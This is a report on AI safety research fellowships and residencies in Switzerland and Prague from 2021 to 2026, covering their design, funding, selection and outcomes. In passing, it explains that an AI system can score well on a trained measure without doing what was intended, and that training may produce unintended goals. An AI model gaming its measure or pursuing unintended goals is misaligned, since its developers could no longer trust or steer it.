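# Summer research fellowships and residencies for AI safety in continental Europe

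## What these programmes are and which ones ran

Summer research fellowships and residencies for AI safety last a few weeks or months. Participants, many of them new to the field, work on ways to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In continental Europe, a few small organisations in Switzerland and the Czech Republic have run these programmes since 2021. Three have left a substantial written record. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran a summer fellowship from 2021 to 2023. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, and its fellows worked partly in Prague in 2022 and 2023. The Prague organisation Epistea ran a residency programme called the Prague Fall Season in the autumns of 2022 and 2023.

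Nearly everything on record about these programmes comes from the people who ran them, usually in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion websites. The dates and head counts below come from these organisers, who were well placed to know them, but their judgements of how well a programme went need more caution.

### AI safety, existential risk and effective altruism

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Technical researchers study how AI models behave and why, while people in AI governance study the laws, standards and institutions that could constrain AI developers. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. This is hard because developers train a system against something they can measure, and a system can score well on that measure without doing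 what the developers intended.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Global catastrophic risks are a wider class of worldwide disasters, including those from which humanity would recover. They include pandemics, which fellows at several of the programmes worked on. The argument for including AI starts with the possibility that machines will outperform people at most kinds of thinking. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, or CERI (2022), told applicants to its summer fellowship that such machines stood to overhaul the world's economic systems and balance of power. Researchers disagree about how likely this is to end in catastrophe, but the fellowships treated it as a possibility and recruited people to work on it.

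Most of the organisers and funders came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means. Effective Altruism Prague, a local group, tells newcomers that some charities achieve 100 times more than others with the same donation, and that choosing the right career can raise a person's impact similarly. One strand of the movement, longtermism, gives great weight to effects on the far future, which makes existential risk an obvious priority. The belief about careers shaped the fellowships just as much, because organisers who hold it run research programmes partly to change what people do afterwards and count a career change as a result alongside a finished paper.

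### Fellowships, residencies and their neighbours

A summer research fellowship is a paid programme of roughly six to twelve weeks in which each participant carries out a research project, usually with a mentor. Mentors are experienced researchers who advise on the content of the project, and most have jobs elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* is a typical recent example. Fellows spend eight weeks on their own project within the organisation's research team, with guidance from a mentor.

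In a residency, people live or work together for a limited period while pursuing their own projects, with or without mentors. The organiser mainly provides space and company. Epistea (2023) argued for the format on the grounds that many possible collaborators are in the same city around large effective altruism conferences, but only briefly and with little support if they stay on.

A fellowship, unlike a residency, can run entirely online, but it can also include a residency. PIBBSS fellows spent the second half of their 2023 programme together in a Prague office, and the organisers, Nora and Dusan (2024), called that part a residency.

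Bootcamps, summer schools and remote research camps recruit from the same pool of people and are easy to confuse with these programmes. A bootcamp teaches skills. ML4Good (2026) advertised four eight-day residential bootcamps in Europe for the summer of 2026, with separate tracks for technical work and for governance and strategy. A summer school offers a few days of lectures and discussion. The sixth Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2026) was planned for 13 to 16 July in Prague. A remote research camp puts people into part-time teams that meet online for several months. The tenth AI Safety Camp ran from 11 January to 20 April 2025 and had 156 team members in 31 teams.

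*Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, a participant's write-up of the 2018 Prague summer school, compares the school's timetable with that of the AI Safety Camp, which met in person in its early years. The school had talks, coffee breaks and social events but no substantial time for participants' own research. The camp had plenty of time for research but little structured programme and no talks by senior researchers. Such differences matter when comparing programmes' results, since it would be unreasonable to expect a paper from an eight-day bootcamp.

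### Where the format came from

The fellowships on the continent followed a model from English and American universities. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, ran a six-week summer fellowship in 2018 and an eight-week one in 2019, which took 11 of about 90 applicants. The Centre then wanted to stop, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, took over the idea in 2020 and moved it online because of the pandemic.

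The Future of Humanity Institute's *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* describes in unusual detail how the programme worked. Applicants sent a CV and a research proposal. The organisers used the proposals only for selection, and fellows could work on something else once admitted. About 300 people applied, about 50 were interviewed, and 27 took part for six weeks. Eighteen volunteers mentored 24 of the fellows, mostly in one weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes, and the other three had no formal mentor. Thirteen fellows worked on AI governance and three on technical AI safety. The remaining 11 worked on biosecurity, policy, or "macrostrategy", which covers broad questions about humanity's long-term prospects.

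The two organisers thought six weeks was a little too short for a research project, but they expected most of the value to come from career changes, contacts and skills, and thought it was long enough for those. They judged the fellowship clearly worth running but not clearly an outstanding success. They also said they had made no deliberate effort to seek negative feedback, which probably made their evaluation too favourable.

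The programme had about 11 applicants for every place, and the organisers had met at least ten more researchers who they thought would have mentored a fellow working on the right topic. A similar programme elsewhere could therefore hope to fill its places without taking people from an existing one.

Programmes that grew out of student groups at Stanford and Cambridge adopted the format. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced a $210,000 grant for stipends in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's summer fellowship (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, 2021). In Cambridge, CERI offered a paid, ten-week, in-person programme from July to September 2022 that was open to undergraduates. CHERI, which had started its fellowship in 2021, belonged to the same family of initiatives, as its name suggests.

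### Forerunners on the continent

Three in-person AI Safety Camps took place before any of the continental fellowships. Linda Linsefors and her co-author wrote that the first was meant to create an "on-ramp" for future researchers, with participants starting concrete research and aiming to publish papers. According to the AI Safety Camp's records, 20 people in five teams met from 12 to 22 April 2018 in Las Palmas on Gran Canaria, a Spanish island off the African coast. The second camp brought 27 people in ten teams to Louti, near Prague, from 4 to 14 October 2018, and the third brought 28 people in nine teams to Madrid from 26 April to 5 May 2019.

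Before the ten-day camp near Prague, AI Safety Camp (2018) asked participants to spend seven weeks in online study groups of three to five people. It asked them to produce a paper, a long blog post or a code repository during the camp. The subjects ranged from decision theory to ways of overseeing AI systems too complex for one person to check.

These camps are part of the format's history, but they were not fellowships in the sense used here. The time in person was too short, and total costs of €547 to €750 per participant were too low to include a stipend. Quality also varied. The organisers thought the Madrid camp was probably their least well organised, and their notes record an experienced researcher's view that it was "on the edge of fundable". The camp planned for Toronto in 2020 moved online, and nearly all later camps were also online. The exception was an invitation-only camp at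 Louti from 9 to 18 October 2022, with 11 people present.

A programme that ran from autumn 2019 to March 2020 came closer to a fellowship. According to the AI Safety Research Program's *AISRP 2019*, 44 people applied with a research proposal and 20 got in. They commented on each other's ideas online for two weeks, then spent five days near Oxford with ten senior researchers, each attending for part of the time, and formed six teams. Each team had two weeks to settle its proposal and ten weeks to work on it remotely. The teams met again for eight days near Prague and drafted technical reports.

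The first PIBBSS fellowship, two years later, had much the same structure, with remote work, one retreat outside Oxford and another near Prague. But its fellows had their own projects and, usually, their own mentors.

### The programmes themselves

Two other programmes come close enough to the definitions to list with the three main cases. Conjecture (2022), an AI safety company in London, ran Refine, which it called an incubator for conceptual alignment research, from August to October 2022. Participants received a stipend, travel and housing. They began in France, for administrative reasons, and then moved to Conjecture's London offices. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk, paid for this first cohort. A few weeks after it finished, the organiser wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that no further cohort was in prospect for the time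 being.

The newest case is AFFINE, a month-long seminar at Hostačov Chateau in the Czech countryside. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) gives the dates as 28 April to 28 May 2026 and the planned size as about 35 people. The organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE*, reports that 30 came. Participants mostly taught one another, with mentors available, and used an app to list the topics they could explain. The organisers did not want research output within the month, and one participant recalled a compulsory session halfway through at which they told everyone to stop producing it. AFFINE was therefore not a research fellowship. It resembled a residency in that people lived and thought together for a fixed time, though they came more to study than to pursue their own projects.

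The table lists fellowships first, then residencies. A dash marks a detail missing from the organisers' posts named in this section.

| Programme | Year | Place | Length | Participants | Subject | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI summer fellowship | 2021 and 2022 | Switzerland | – | – | Existential and other catastrophic risks | CHERI, now Pivotal Research |
| CHERI summer fellowship | 2023 | Geneva | 8 weeks | – | Global catastrophic risks, especially governance | CHERI |
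| PIBBSS fellowship | 2022 | Remote; retreats near Oxford and Prague; optional stay in Prague | 12 weeks | 20 fellows | AI alignment, drawing on other disciplines | PIBBSS |
| PIBBSS fellowship | 2023 | Remote, then Prague | 3 months, 6 weeks of them in Prague | 18 fellows | AI alignment, drawing on other disciplines | Nora and Dusan for PIBBSS |
| Refine | 2022 | France, then London | August to October | – | Conceptual alignment research | Conjecture |
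| Prague Fall Season (pilot) | 2022 | Prague | September to December | 25 long-term residents, over 300 visitors | – | Epistea |
| Epistea Residency, in the Prague Fall Season | 2023 | Prague | 10 weeks | 6 to 10 teams of 3 to 5 (plan) | Rationality and epistemics | Epistea |
| AFFINE seminar (borderline) | 2026 | Hostačov, Czech Republic | 1 month | 30 | Alignment theory | AFFINE |

The Swiss fellowship is a borderline case because CHERI (2023) invited applications for the summer in Geneva from people interested in global catastrophic risks, of which AI is only one. It especially wanted fellows working on governance, because it had close connections with policy organisations, but it also expected several with more technical questions. Fellow counts, satisfaction scores and career outcomes for a whole CHERI cohort therefore don't describe only people working on AI safety.

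The second edition of PIBBSS, in 2023, has a much better claim to be a continental programme than the first, in 2022. In 2022 the Prague office was optional, so a fellow could attend one retreat near Prague and otherwise work from home or visit a mentor. In 2023 the whole cohort worked in Prague for six weeks, so any benefit from living and working together there should show up more clearly in that year's results.

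Of the programmes covered here, Epistea's 2023 residency is the least directly about AI safety. Its topic was epistemics, the study and practice of forming accurate beliefs, alone or in groups. Epistea compared the residency to PIBBSS, with epistemics in place of AI alignment, but left room for projects that served both. The table gives the number of teams Epistea hoped for in an announcement made before the residency began, not the number that took part.

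The table has no rows for 2024 or 2025. By then the two main summer fellowships had moved to London. CHERI, renamed Pivotal Research, held its fourth fellowship there (Pivotal Research, 2024), and so did PIBBSS with its 2024 fellowship, according to its *Retrospective*. PIBBSS was in London again in summer 2026 and announced a winter fellowship in Cape Town (PIBBSS, 2026). On the continent, AFFINE's organisers hope to hold another seminar as early as the end of 2026 and to add a longer fellowship. In February 2026 they had money for the first seminar but were still raising funds for the 11 months planned after it.

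## How the summer fellowships were designed

CHERI and PIBBSS both offered newcomers a paid summer of research. CHERI took students and recent graduates who wanted to find out whether research on catastrophic risks suited them, while PIBBSS looked for people who already did research in another field and were new to AI safety. Most of the differences between the two programmes, from the application deadline to the timetable, follow from this choice of participants.

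### Switzerland in 2021

CHERI was a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative* describes its purpose as helping students, researchers and professors do useful work on global catastrophic risks, through training and contacts. Its founder, Naomi Nederlof, planned a six-week first summer programme for up to ten undergraduate or graduate students in Switzerland.

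The Long-Term Future Fund helped pay the stipends. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager at the fund, explained why in its *May 2021* grant report. He thought the plan was fairly safe in one respect, because the effective altruism group in Geneva had run in-person events without notable problems and ten students were few enough to manage. But nobody had run this programme before, the planning was still at an early stage, and Nederlof needed more advisers for the students.

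Gooen was even less sure about who would apply. Similar programmes, such as Stanford's, took applicants from anywhere in the world, so a promising student at a Swiss university might go to one of those. He couldn't tell how many good students would be left for a programme that recruited only in Switzerland.

He was more optimistic because the Future of Humanity Institute's fellowship, which he thought had been good but smaller than ideal, wasn't running in 2021, so an extra programme elsewhere looked useful. He also noted that the Geneva group had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, though these researchers typically moved away afterwards, largely because the longtermist organisations were elsewhere. He didn't expect much from the students' projects themselves, because such summer projects often didn't seem directly useful to him, though they could hint at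 more useful work later.

At first CHERI invited students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, including people who were starting or finishing their studies that year. It then seems to have opened the programme to applicants from the rest of Europe, including the United Kingdom. Gooen had the impression that this happened after the fund had made its decision, because more people around the world wanted a place that summer than expected.

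Some of that demand came from other summer programmes that had run out of room and referred students to CHERI. *July 2021*, another of the fund's reports (by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues), describes a further grant for four of these students, whom CHERI had told that it could take them but might not be able to pay them. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, was unsure about the quality of such a new programme, but thought some students would learn and become more involved just from having a somewhat structured place to do research. She also thought that giving stipends to only some fellows could create an unhealthy dynamic in the cohort.

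So in this small case, students were moving in the opposite direction from the one Gooen had feared. The grant also gives a rough idea of CHERI's stipends in its first year. It was $11,094, or about $2,800 a student, and had to cover staff hours and retreat costs as well as stipends. If it fully paid for the four places, the 2021 stipend was less than half of what CHERI paid a year later.

### Switzerland in 2022

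For 2022 CHERI lengthened the fellowship to eight weeks, from 4 July to 28 August. About 80 people applied and 21 took part. These figures come from CHERI's organisers, who compared notes that summer with their counterparts at Stanford and Cambridge. Some of the details CHERI's organisers gave were plans from the start of the programme.

Fellows worked remotely for most of the eight weeks. They met in person for eight of the 56 days, from Monday to Friday in the first week and again for the final weekend. CHERI also offered two optional co-working events, and a small group of fellows was arranging to stay somewhere together.

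The organisers chose this timetable to test whether a programme held partly in person could provide most of the benefits of one held entirely in person. If so, an organiser could run a fellowship without housing 20 people for a whole summer, which is expensive in Switzerland. The other two programmes were useful comparisons. Cambridge housed its fellows in a college and gave them a shared office for ten weeks. Stanford had 12 fellows in person and 21 working remotely, and brought everyone together for one week in late July.

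Each CHERI fellow received CHF 6,000 for eight weeks, then worth about $6,000, plus travel and accommodation for the in-person parts. CHERI had planned to pay much less but raised the amount to match Stanford and Cambridge. Stanford paid $7,500 for ten weeks, so both it and CHERI paid about $750 a week. Cambridge paid £5,600 for ten weeks, or a little over $700 a week at the organisers' exchange rate, and also covered accommodation and food throughout. The three programmes were recruiting at the same time from overlapping groups, so a much lower stipend would have made it harder for CHERI to attract applicants who had a choice.

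### How CHERI chose its 2022 fellows

Selection had two rounds. In the first, applicants either described a research project on one page or listed five questions they might research. The second option let people apply before they had settled on a project. It probably also gave the organisers different information, since a project outline is evidence that someone can plan a piece of work, while a list of questions is better evidence of whether they can recognise a topic worth working on.

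In the second round, applicants had an interview and filled in a survey about the quality of their reasoning, which included a short essay. This gave the organisers a sample of each person's thinking that didn't depend on grades or publications, which is important when many applicants are students, since few of them will have published anything.

Stanford and Cambridge assessed applicants differently. Stanford asked for short written answers and no project proposal. A programme coordinator and the manager for the applicant's subject area assessed the answers, and the manager then interviewed the applicant. Cambridge set an essay that took about two hours. Two people marked each essay without knowing who had written it, and an interview followed.

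CHERI also differed in choosing some fellows because they were less familiar with existential risk and effective altruism, as Nederlof later explained. Most applicants in this group had heard about the programme through newsletters at Swiss universities. Nederlof argued that students already committed to the field had a good chance of getting into a similar programme, so a place at CHERI might not change much for them, whereas students who had barely heard of the field might never enter it otherwise. She called these newcomers high-risk and high-reward, because they were also more likely to lose interest.

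### What the 2022 acceptance rates show

The three programmes ran in the same summer with similar stipends and numbers of places, so ranking them by acceptance rate may seem reasonable.

| Programme | Applications | Participants | Share of applications | Applications per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI | about 80 | 21 | 26% | 4 |
| Stanford | about 325 | 33 | 10% | 10 |
| Cambridge | about 650 | 24 | 4% | 27 |

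On these figures, an applicant to CHERI was about seven times as likely to get a place as an applicant to Cambridge. That doesn't mean Cambridge's fellows were better, or even that its admission standard was higher.

The number of participants varies much less than the number of applications, so acceptance rates mostly reflect how many people applied, which depends a good deal on advertising. Cambridge spent about £500 on LinkedIn and Facebook advertisements, while CHERI relied on personal messages, discussion groups, a conference and the university newsletters. If CHERI had also advertised widely and received another 570 applications, none of them good enough, it would have admitted the same 21 people, but its acceptance rate would have fallen from 26% to 3%.

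Eligibility also affects the numbers. CERI, the Cambridge initiative, invited all aspiring researchers to apply. The call for applications from SERI, the Stanford initiative, was also open to anyone, though it mainly sought students (SERI, 2022). But SERI couldn't help with visas, so international applicants could compete only for the remote places. Stanford's 10% therefore combines places in Berkeley with remote places, and the odds for each may have been quite different.

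Cambridge's essay took about two hours, and SERI expected most people to need one to four hours for its form, so the effort of applying probably doesn't explain Cambridge's large total. If anything, a demanding form should put off casual applicants.

The table counts only people who took part, so it leaves out anyone who turned down an offer. If CHERI had made 25 offers and four people had declined, its true acceptance rate would have been 31%. A newer, less well-known programme could easily lose more people this way than its rivals, particularly when students apply to several programmes at once.

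Finally, some of the programmes selected for different things. An organiser at Cambridge thought that, with over 650 applications for about 24 places, the programme might have filtered more heavily for earlier involvement with existential risk. CHERI deliberately reserved some places for people without that involvement. A student with a strong academic record but no background in the field might therefore have had a better chance at CHERI.

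The figures show that CHERI had far fewer people to choose from. With four applications for each place, an organiser can't be very selective, and Cambridge probably had more strong candidates to turn away. The gap also suggests that Gooen's worry about the supply of applicants was reasonable, even after CHERI had started to recruit beyond Switzerland. But comparing the standards of the three programmes would require marking all their applicants on the same task, or following the careers of the people they rejected.

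### Geneva in 2023

In 2023 CHERI gave up the mostly remote timetable and brought the fellows to Geneva for the full eight weeks, from 3 July to 27 August. The change fitted the new emphasis on governance, because fellows get little from CHERI's connections with policy organisations unless they are in Geneva to meet the people who work there. In its call for applications, CHERI (2023) promised a shared office at a policy hub, access to the United Nations library, and talks and workshops by researchers from across Europe.

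The stipend fell slightly, to $5,500, or just under $690 a week. But CHERI now provided free accommodation for the whole summer and helped with travel, so most fellows were probably better off than in 2022, when it covered accommodation for only a few days.

The eligibility rules no longer included a connection with Swiss universities. Bachelor's, master's and doctoral students in any subject could apply, as could people who were about to start a degree or had graduated within the past year. Applicants had to be free to do research full-time in Geneva, and CHERI offered to help with short-stay visas. The programme was still meant for people early in their careers, and CHERI listed testing one's fit for research among the main benefits.

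Selection became quicker, with applications closing on 16 April and CHERI planning to send final decisions by 28 April, 12 days later. Applicants completed a few short tasks, which CHERI expected to take 60 to 90 minutes. Those who got through had a 20-minute interview in the week of 24 April. CHERI also offered to try to speed up the process for applicants who needed an earlier answer.

A shorter form makes sense for a programme that had attracted only 80 applicants the year before. CHERI wrote that many excellent candidates hesitate to apply, and it encouraged unsure people to apply anyway. Someone who doubts their chances is more likely to spend an hour on an application than to work out a research project for it. But the organisers also learn less about each applicant. An hour of tasks and a 20-minute conversation may identify people who think clearly, but they're weaker evidence of whether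 someone can choose a question and keep working on it for eight weeks.

### The idea behind PIBBSS

PIBBSS started from the problem that many AI alignment researchers want to know how future AI systems will behave but can't experiment on systems that nobody has built. One way around this is to study existing systems that resemble them in the relevant respects. Brains, ecosystems, languages and societies all adapt to their surroundings and keep working when conditions change, and other disciplines have long studied them.

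Alignment researchers were already borrowing from these disciplines. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors, for example, had used human evolution to think about how training an AI system can go wrong. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many surviving descendants, but humans pursue many other goals. Training might similarly produce an AI system with unintended goals.

Nora Ammann and TJ, who organised the first fellowship, thought that researchers were missing many useful analogies of this kind and not developing others properly. To use one well, a researcher has to understand both alignment and the other field in detail, notice which ideas they share, and work out whether the comparison holds and where it breaks down. Few alignment researchers had time to become experts in a second discipline, and most experts in the other disciplines knew little about alignment and had no professional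 reason to learn. The fellowship would pay these experts to spend a summer working with an alignment researcher.

One sample project for 2022 shows how this was supposed to work. Some ecologists think tropical rainforests contain so many species because so much energy flows through them. Many organisms there get their energy in fairly simple, specialised ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and some of them are better at finding food in a variety of ways. AI researchers, meanwhile, were debating whether to expect single systems with general abilities or large collections of specialised ones. A fellow with a background in ecology would check whether the ecological pattern holds in other places, such as deserts and oceans, and whether existing models can explain it. The fellow would then ask whether those models can help explain how money and computing power affect the kinds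 of AI system that companies build.

The organisers recognised that an analogy like this could be shallow. Companies design AI systems deliberately, while species evolve, so a pattern in rainforests might reveal nothing about the AI industry. The organisers also accepted that telling a good analogy from a bad one takes a lot of work, and that people from different disciplines often misunderstand each other.

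The organisers said that alignment researchers would propose the projects, so that fellows worked on comparisons that someone in the field wanted to explore. They expected the fellow to know enough about the discipline being compared with AI to spot a superficial resemblance, and the mentor to know enough about AI to spot a misunderstanding of it. They also said the programme would be worthwhile even if only a small fraction of the projects produced useful results.

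These safeguards rely heavily on the mentors. A researcher keen enough on an analogy to propose a project about it isn't the most sceptical judge of whether the analogy has worked. The organisers counted on the wider research community for further criticism, but other researchers couldn't criticise much of the first cohort's work for a long time because it was slow to appear.

*December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues), the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants from the second half of that year, raises a different concern. Fellows with strong backgrounds in other disciplines might do one project on AI safety and then return to their own fields. The fund decided to pay for the programme anyway, largely because of the mentors who were keen to take part, and partly to find out how many fellows would stay in AI safety. The fund was taking the same gamble that Nederlof described in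 Switzerland, but on established researchers instead of students.

The two fellowships also had organisational ties. The fund listed its PIBBSS grant under Effective Altruism Switzerland, CHERI's parent organisation. PIBBSS's *Extended Deadline* announcement for 2022 named CHERI as a partner, along with the Stanford initiative and the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague. The following year, PIBBSS (2023) named only the Prague centre.

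### PIBBSS in 2022

The organisers advertised a programme of 10 to 12 weeks and settled on 12, from mid-June to early September. They asked for graduate-level research experience or its equivalent. In its review of that summer, PIBBSS gives an approximate breakdown of the 20 fellows by field: five from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. The organisers had hoped for more people from law, political theory and similar subjects, and regarded the shortage as a missed opportunity.

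Many of these fellows knew little about AI risk, so before the fellowship they took part in a six-week reading group that introduced the main ideas. Fellows were involved for about 18 weeks, including the reading group.

The teaching continued at the first retreat, outside Oxford, at the beginning of the summer. Some sessions explained the basic arguments about AI risk, such as why systems with very different goals might all try to acquire resources. Others dealt with research methods, including how to recognise when an analogy fails. Introductory lectures covered information theory and reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through rewards. The organisers also gave an overview of open research questions to help fellows see where their own knowledge might be useful.

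The second retreat took place near Prague a few weeks before the fellowship ended. The fellows presented their progress and asked for comments. They also practised a technique for finding the point on which a scientific disagreement depends. One disagreement they used was about whether human thought and the behaviour of cells involve fundamentally different kinds of representation. The organisers held the retreat next to that year's Human-Aligned AI Summer School, which made it easy to attend both.

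Apart from the retreats, the fellows had weekly check-ins, a series of talks, optional co-working sessions and some research help from the organisers. They received $3,000 a month, and PIBBSS helped pay for travel and accommodation if they visited their mentor or stayed in Prague. The organisers expected full-time work but allowed exceptions, which probably made it easier for researchers with existing jobs and commitments to take part.

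### What the organisers changed for 2023

The PIBBSS organisers concluded that fellows with little research experience had found the summer harder and would have benefited from more structure. They still thought it was sometimes worth taking people at an early stage, but became less likely to accept anyone without graduate-level research experience.

A second problem was that many fellows knew little about machine learning. This mattered less for abstract projects, such as those on what it means for a system to have goals, because philosophers and decision theorists already discuss such questions in similar terms. It mattered a great deal for projects on the kind of AI systems that companies were building. A biologist who wanted to apply evolutionary theory to the training of a neural network, for example, first had to work out which parts of the two processes corresponded. The fellows whose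 projects of this kind went well tended to already know some machine learning. The organisers therefore decided to look for that knowledge in people who wanted to work on such projects, and to teach more of it during the programme.

The organisers also found that academic careers could conflict with the fellowship. Some fellows had other obligations that left them less time for it, or had reasons to choose topics and kinds of publication that would help them in their own discipline. The organisers said they would be more careful about admitting people in this position.

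That was difficult to combine with the wish for more experienced fellows. The 18 fellows in 2023 had on average about three years more research experience than the 2022 cohort, and were typically late-stage PhD students or postdoctoral researchers. Such researchers usually need publications in their own field to get their next job. The organisers responded mainly by asking for regular project reports, which gave fellows an incentive to produce something during the summer whatever their other commitments.

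The biggest change was the six-week residency in Prague, for which PIBBSS provided accommodation and a shared office at Fixed Point, Epistea's coworking house. Retreats of four to five days opened and closed the programme. The year before, fellows who stayed at home had seen the rest of the cohort mainly at the retreats and online. PIBBSS concluded that having everyone in one place contributed significantly to the fellows' research, their understanding of AI risk and their motivation to work on it.

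The organisers were well placed to see how people worked together, but they couldn't separate the effect of the residency from the other changes. The 2023 fellows were also more experienced and had the new reports to keep them on schedule. Any of these differences could have improved the research.

Two people ran the programme, together working the equivalent of about one and a half full-time jobs, or one full-time post for every 12 fellows. Outsiders helped evaluate applications, lead the reading groups and build software to manage the applications.

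### The two designs compared

Both organisations greatly increased the time that fellows spent together between 2022 and 2023, as the table shows.

| Fellowship | People the organisers wanted | Time in one place | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI 2022 | Students, including some new to existential risk | One week and one weekend | For the in-person parts |
| CHERI 2023 | Students and recent graduates in any subject | All eight weeks, in Geneva | For the whole fellowship |
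| PIBBSS 2022 | Researchers from other fields | Two retreats, with Prague optional | Financial support for stays |
| PIBBSS 2023 | Researchers from other fields, more experienced than before | Six weeks in Prague, plus the opening retreat | For the six weeks in Prague |

The two programmes made different assumptions about what fellows already knew. PIBBSS assumed that fellows had research skills, and spent six weeks before the 2022 fellowship and much of the first retreat teaching them about AI risk. CHERI couldn't assume that undergraduates had research skills, so a project with an experienced adviser was a large part of the training. It could expect applicants from effective altruism groups to know about existential risk, but not those who had come through the university newsletters.

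PIBBSS (2023) closed applications on 5 February, more than four months before its fellowship started in mid-June. It also held two online information sessions for prospective applicants. CHERI closed applications 11 weeks before its start. PIBBSS had to match specialists in fields such as neuroscience with alignment researchers who had suitable projects, which helps to explain why it needed more time. Academics also have to arrange a summer away from their usual work well in advance.

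Pay didn't rise with experience. In 2022, PIBBSS paid its fellows, including postdoctoral researchers, $3,000 a month, or about $690 a week. CHERI paid its students, including undergraduates, slightly more per week that year and almost exactly $690 in 2023, though PIBBSS paid for a longer period.

The programmes' different subjects also gave the organisers different reasons to bring fellows together in person. CHERI moved its fellows to Geneva partly for the policy organisations there. PIBBSS fellows benefited mainly from each other, since a philosopher and a physicist who share an office can test each other's ideas more easily than they could online.

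Neither organisation returned to a mostly remote programme the following year. Pivotal Research (2024), formerly CHERI, offered nine weeks in London and added research managers, who help fellows plan and finish their projects without setting the scientific direction. PIBBSS extended its residency to the full three months. It dropped the closing retreat to save money, and the organisers later said that a clear ending had been more valuable than they had realised.

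## The residency model: the Prague Fall Season

The organisers of the Prague Fall Season mainly wanted to bring people together, whereas CHERI and PIBBSS brought their fellows together to help them with their research. In 2022 the organisers invited people to spend the autumn in Prague and let them choose what to work on. In 2023 they kept the format but asked for teams with projects on how people reason.

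### Epistea and its house

Epistea ran the season. Jan Kulveit and a few collaborators had founded it three years earlier, in 2019, for research and teaching on rationality, meaning skill at thinking clearly and making decisions. According to Epistea, they ran one experimental workshop that summer and planned a series for 2020, but the pandemic stopped those plans and most of the original staff left. In 2022 Irena Kotíková needed an organisation to receive and manage the money for her projects, so she and Kulveit relaunched Epistea as an umbrella organisation, with her in charge.

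By May 2023 Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors, who also arranged payments, travel, visas and events for other groups. These included PIBBSS, the Human-Aligned AI Summer School and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group. All three worked on AI alignment, so Epistea supported AI safety work even when its own programmes covered other topics.

The season took place at Fixed Point, a five-storey house beside a park in central Prague. According to Epistea, the house had up to 50 desks, a common room for up to 60 people, a guesthouse with up to ten beds, two kitchens, a garden, a small gym and a nap room. Epistea named it after the mathematical term for a value that a function leaves unchanged, because theorems about fixed points appear in almost all the fields that people in the house worked on.

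Epistea subsidised the house at first. During 2023 the house moved to paid membership, which cost €880 a month for a desk, lunches and 24-hour access, with discounts for people who couldn't afford that. The PIBBSS fellows worked there that summer.

### The argument for a season

Kotíková's team organised an effective altruism conference in Prague in May 2022. They enjoyed it but regretted that everyone was in town for only a weekend, so they decided to hold a 12-week version.

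Big conferences already bring possible collaborators together for a few days, but Epistea (2023) pointed out that visitors have no reason to think staying longer would be useful. An organiser can give them a reason by announcing a period of several weeks and providing desks and events.

The announcement is important because a researcher gains little from spending October in Prague unless others come too. The season's website, Prague Fall Season (2022), called the autumn's events a "Schelling point", a game theory term for an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

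People who want to work near others in their field usually have to move to a city such as London, and many would rather live elsewhere. The organisers made the season temporary so that these people could have the company for a few months and then go home. They hoped other cities would take turns, perhaps with a winter season in the San Francisco Bay Area, and thought this might reduce air travel. It would do so only if people replaced several short trips with one long stay, rather than coming to Prague and still flying to all the usual conferences, which would add to their travel.

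The organisers considered Prague a second-tier centre for effective altruism. It had about 20 people working full-time in or with organisations the organisers thought were high-impact, and about a hundred in the wider community. Visitors had some local people to meet, but not enough to fill a 50-desk house, so the season depended on bringing in others.

One risk is that organisers in several cities could be paying to attract the same people. If a researcher leaves a busy office in Oxford for a busy office in Prague, the number of possible collaborations may hardly change. The case for moving is much stronger for someone who works alone or in a city with few colleagues. Kotíková wanted the season to be easier for people from mainland Europe to reach, which suggests that she had some of these people in mind.

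Holding many events close together is also hard on the people who run them. In 2019 Epistea scheduled its experimental workshop back to back with the Human-Aligned AI Summer School so that people could attend both. The organisers later called this a "logistical nightmare" and thought it probably hadn't been worth it. In 2022 the season applied the same idea to a whole autumn.

### The 2022 pilot

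Residents could stay for up to three months between September and November. Epistea offered them a stipend, a desk and a retreat near Prague, and paid for travel and accommodation. The website suggested that the residency would suit several groups, whose members would not necessarily have a research question: remote workers who wanted a change of scenery, people starting a project or facing a big decision, and people who wanted to spend the autumn among others like them.

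Epistea reported 25 long-term residents and more than 300 international visitors between September and December. *A New Model for Global Community Building*, a set of lecture notes from Kotíková's talk at a Berlin conference in 2023, records 27 residents, who stayed for 9.2 weeks on average. If all their stays fell within the 13 weeks from September to November, about 19 residents were there at any one time. The organisers had aimed for an average of 30 to 60 extra people staying for longer periods. The residents alone fell well short of that, though some visitors also made long stays.

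The visitor numbers are harder to reconcile. According to the lecture notes, Epistea tracked about 150 visitors and added 357 people to the season's Slack workspace. Epistea also reports that 350 people visited the house that year, which is close to the Slack figure. The higher totals may therefore include residents, local people and workshop participants. The difference matters for the argument behind the season, because someone who came for an evening event had no more time to start a collaboration than someone at a weekend conference.

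According to the notes, the house had 55 to 60 people at once at its peak, and there were more than 70 events over the autumn, including an AI Safety Camp and a retreat for people who ran effective altruism groups in Eastern Europe.

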